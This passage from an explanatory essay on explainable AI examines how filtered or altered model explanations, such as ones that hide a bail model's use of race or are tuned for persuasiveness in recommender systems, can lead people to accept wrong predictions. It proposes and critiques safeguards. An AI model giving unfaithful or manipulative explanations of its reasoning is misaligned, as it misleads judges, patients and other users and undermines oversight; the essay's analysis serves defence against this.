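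The button also helps only if the full explanation is accurate. If somebody left race out of that explanation, or made up the scores as Li and Yin did, opening it would not expose the omission or the false scores. The system would need to keep an explanation computed from the model itself, before any filtering.

### Never filtering forbidden features

Always displaying forbidden features when the model uses them would reverse what Lakkaraju and Bastani did with the law students' votes.

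The study gives indirect evidence that a filter would work if it had a rule protecting forbidden features from removal. One explanation included the features people wanted but also race and gender, and only 10% of the people who saw it trusted the model. Seeing the forbidden features was apparently enough to put people off. But this group had only about ten people, and the study did not test a filter with such a rule.

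The rule fails if the model relies on a proxy for race, such as renting in the invented example, or if the underlying explanation replaces race with a correlated feature before the filter runs. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest causal explanations, which try to establish how changing one feature would affect a prediction. These could reveal whether the model uses race directly, but Lakkaraju and Bastani did not test this, and a person would still have to decide whether renting was an acceptable reason.

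### Separating the filter from the profit

The same filter can inform or persuade depending on who sets it and why, so there is a case for giving the job to someone who gains nothing when users accept the AI's advice. A court, rather than the vendor, could choose the panel for a bail model. Lai and colleagues ask how to regulate developers who might deliberately misrepresent users, but leave the question open.

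The conflict of interest is plain in recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or videos. *Measuring "Why" in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate such systems' explanations, lists persuasiveness as a standard goal. A persuasive explanation makes users more likely to interact with the recommended item, which mainly serves sellers and content creators, and it doesn't have to be honest about how the system works. Judges and patients should not have to allow for persuasion in the explanations they receive, even if shoppers may not mind some.

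None of the experiments described here tested this separation. It would probably need to cover data as well as filters, since Li and Yin built useful decision models with data from fewer than 100 people per task. They argue that companies should secure records of how people respond to AI advice, because anyone who has them could use them to manipulate explanations.

Telling users who set the filter may not be enough. Rahman and colleagues recommend that an AI reveal which outcome it is arguing for, whose interests that serves and how personal information changed its argument. They also suggest showing people an unpersonalised version and letting them remove personal details before the AI tries to persuade them. They tested none of these ideas, but participants in their study recognised the tailoring and it influenced them anyway, which is a reason to doubt that disclosure alone would work.

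### Measuring acceptance of wrong predictions

The last safeguard is to check how often people accept the AI's mistakes with and without the filter. Researchers have used this measure in several experiments, including Lai and colleagues', and it can detect effects that ratings miss. Li and Yin's participants rated altered explanations much the same as real ones but made different decisions. In the May 2026 experiment, written explanations seemed to make little difference judging by overall accuracy, and only a separate analysis of the AI's wrong predictions suggested that people might be accepting more of them.

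Nobody seems to have tested a continuing safeguard that requires a developer to withdraw a filter if people start to accept more of the model's mistakes. This would require cases with known answers. A company could mix some into people's ordinary work, but it would have to make sure nobody acted on a deliberately wrong prediction.

An overall figure could still hide unfairness. Suppose the AI makes 100 wrong predictions, 50 about men and 50 about women, and people accept 40% of them in each group. A new filter raises this to 60% for men and lowers it to 20% for women. People still accept 40 of the 100 wrong predictions, so the overall figure doesn't change. The developer would have to report the figures for each group, as well as how often people accept correct predictions.

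The measure also can't detect a model that makes correct predictions for unacceptable reasons. The bail model was right about most defendants, but its use of race would have been objectionable even in those cases.

A good score also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that when people perform better with an explanation, it may only mean that the explanation looks more plausible when the model is right. A system could colour sensible words when the classifier was confident and meaningless ones when it was not. People would probably catch more errors, even though the colours had nothing to do with the classifier's reasons. Li and Yin's accuracy gains have the same limitation. Testing faithfulness requires comparing the displayed reasons with the model's behaviour, for example by removing a highlighted word and checking whether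 the prediction changes.
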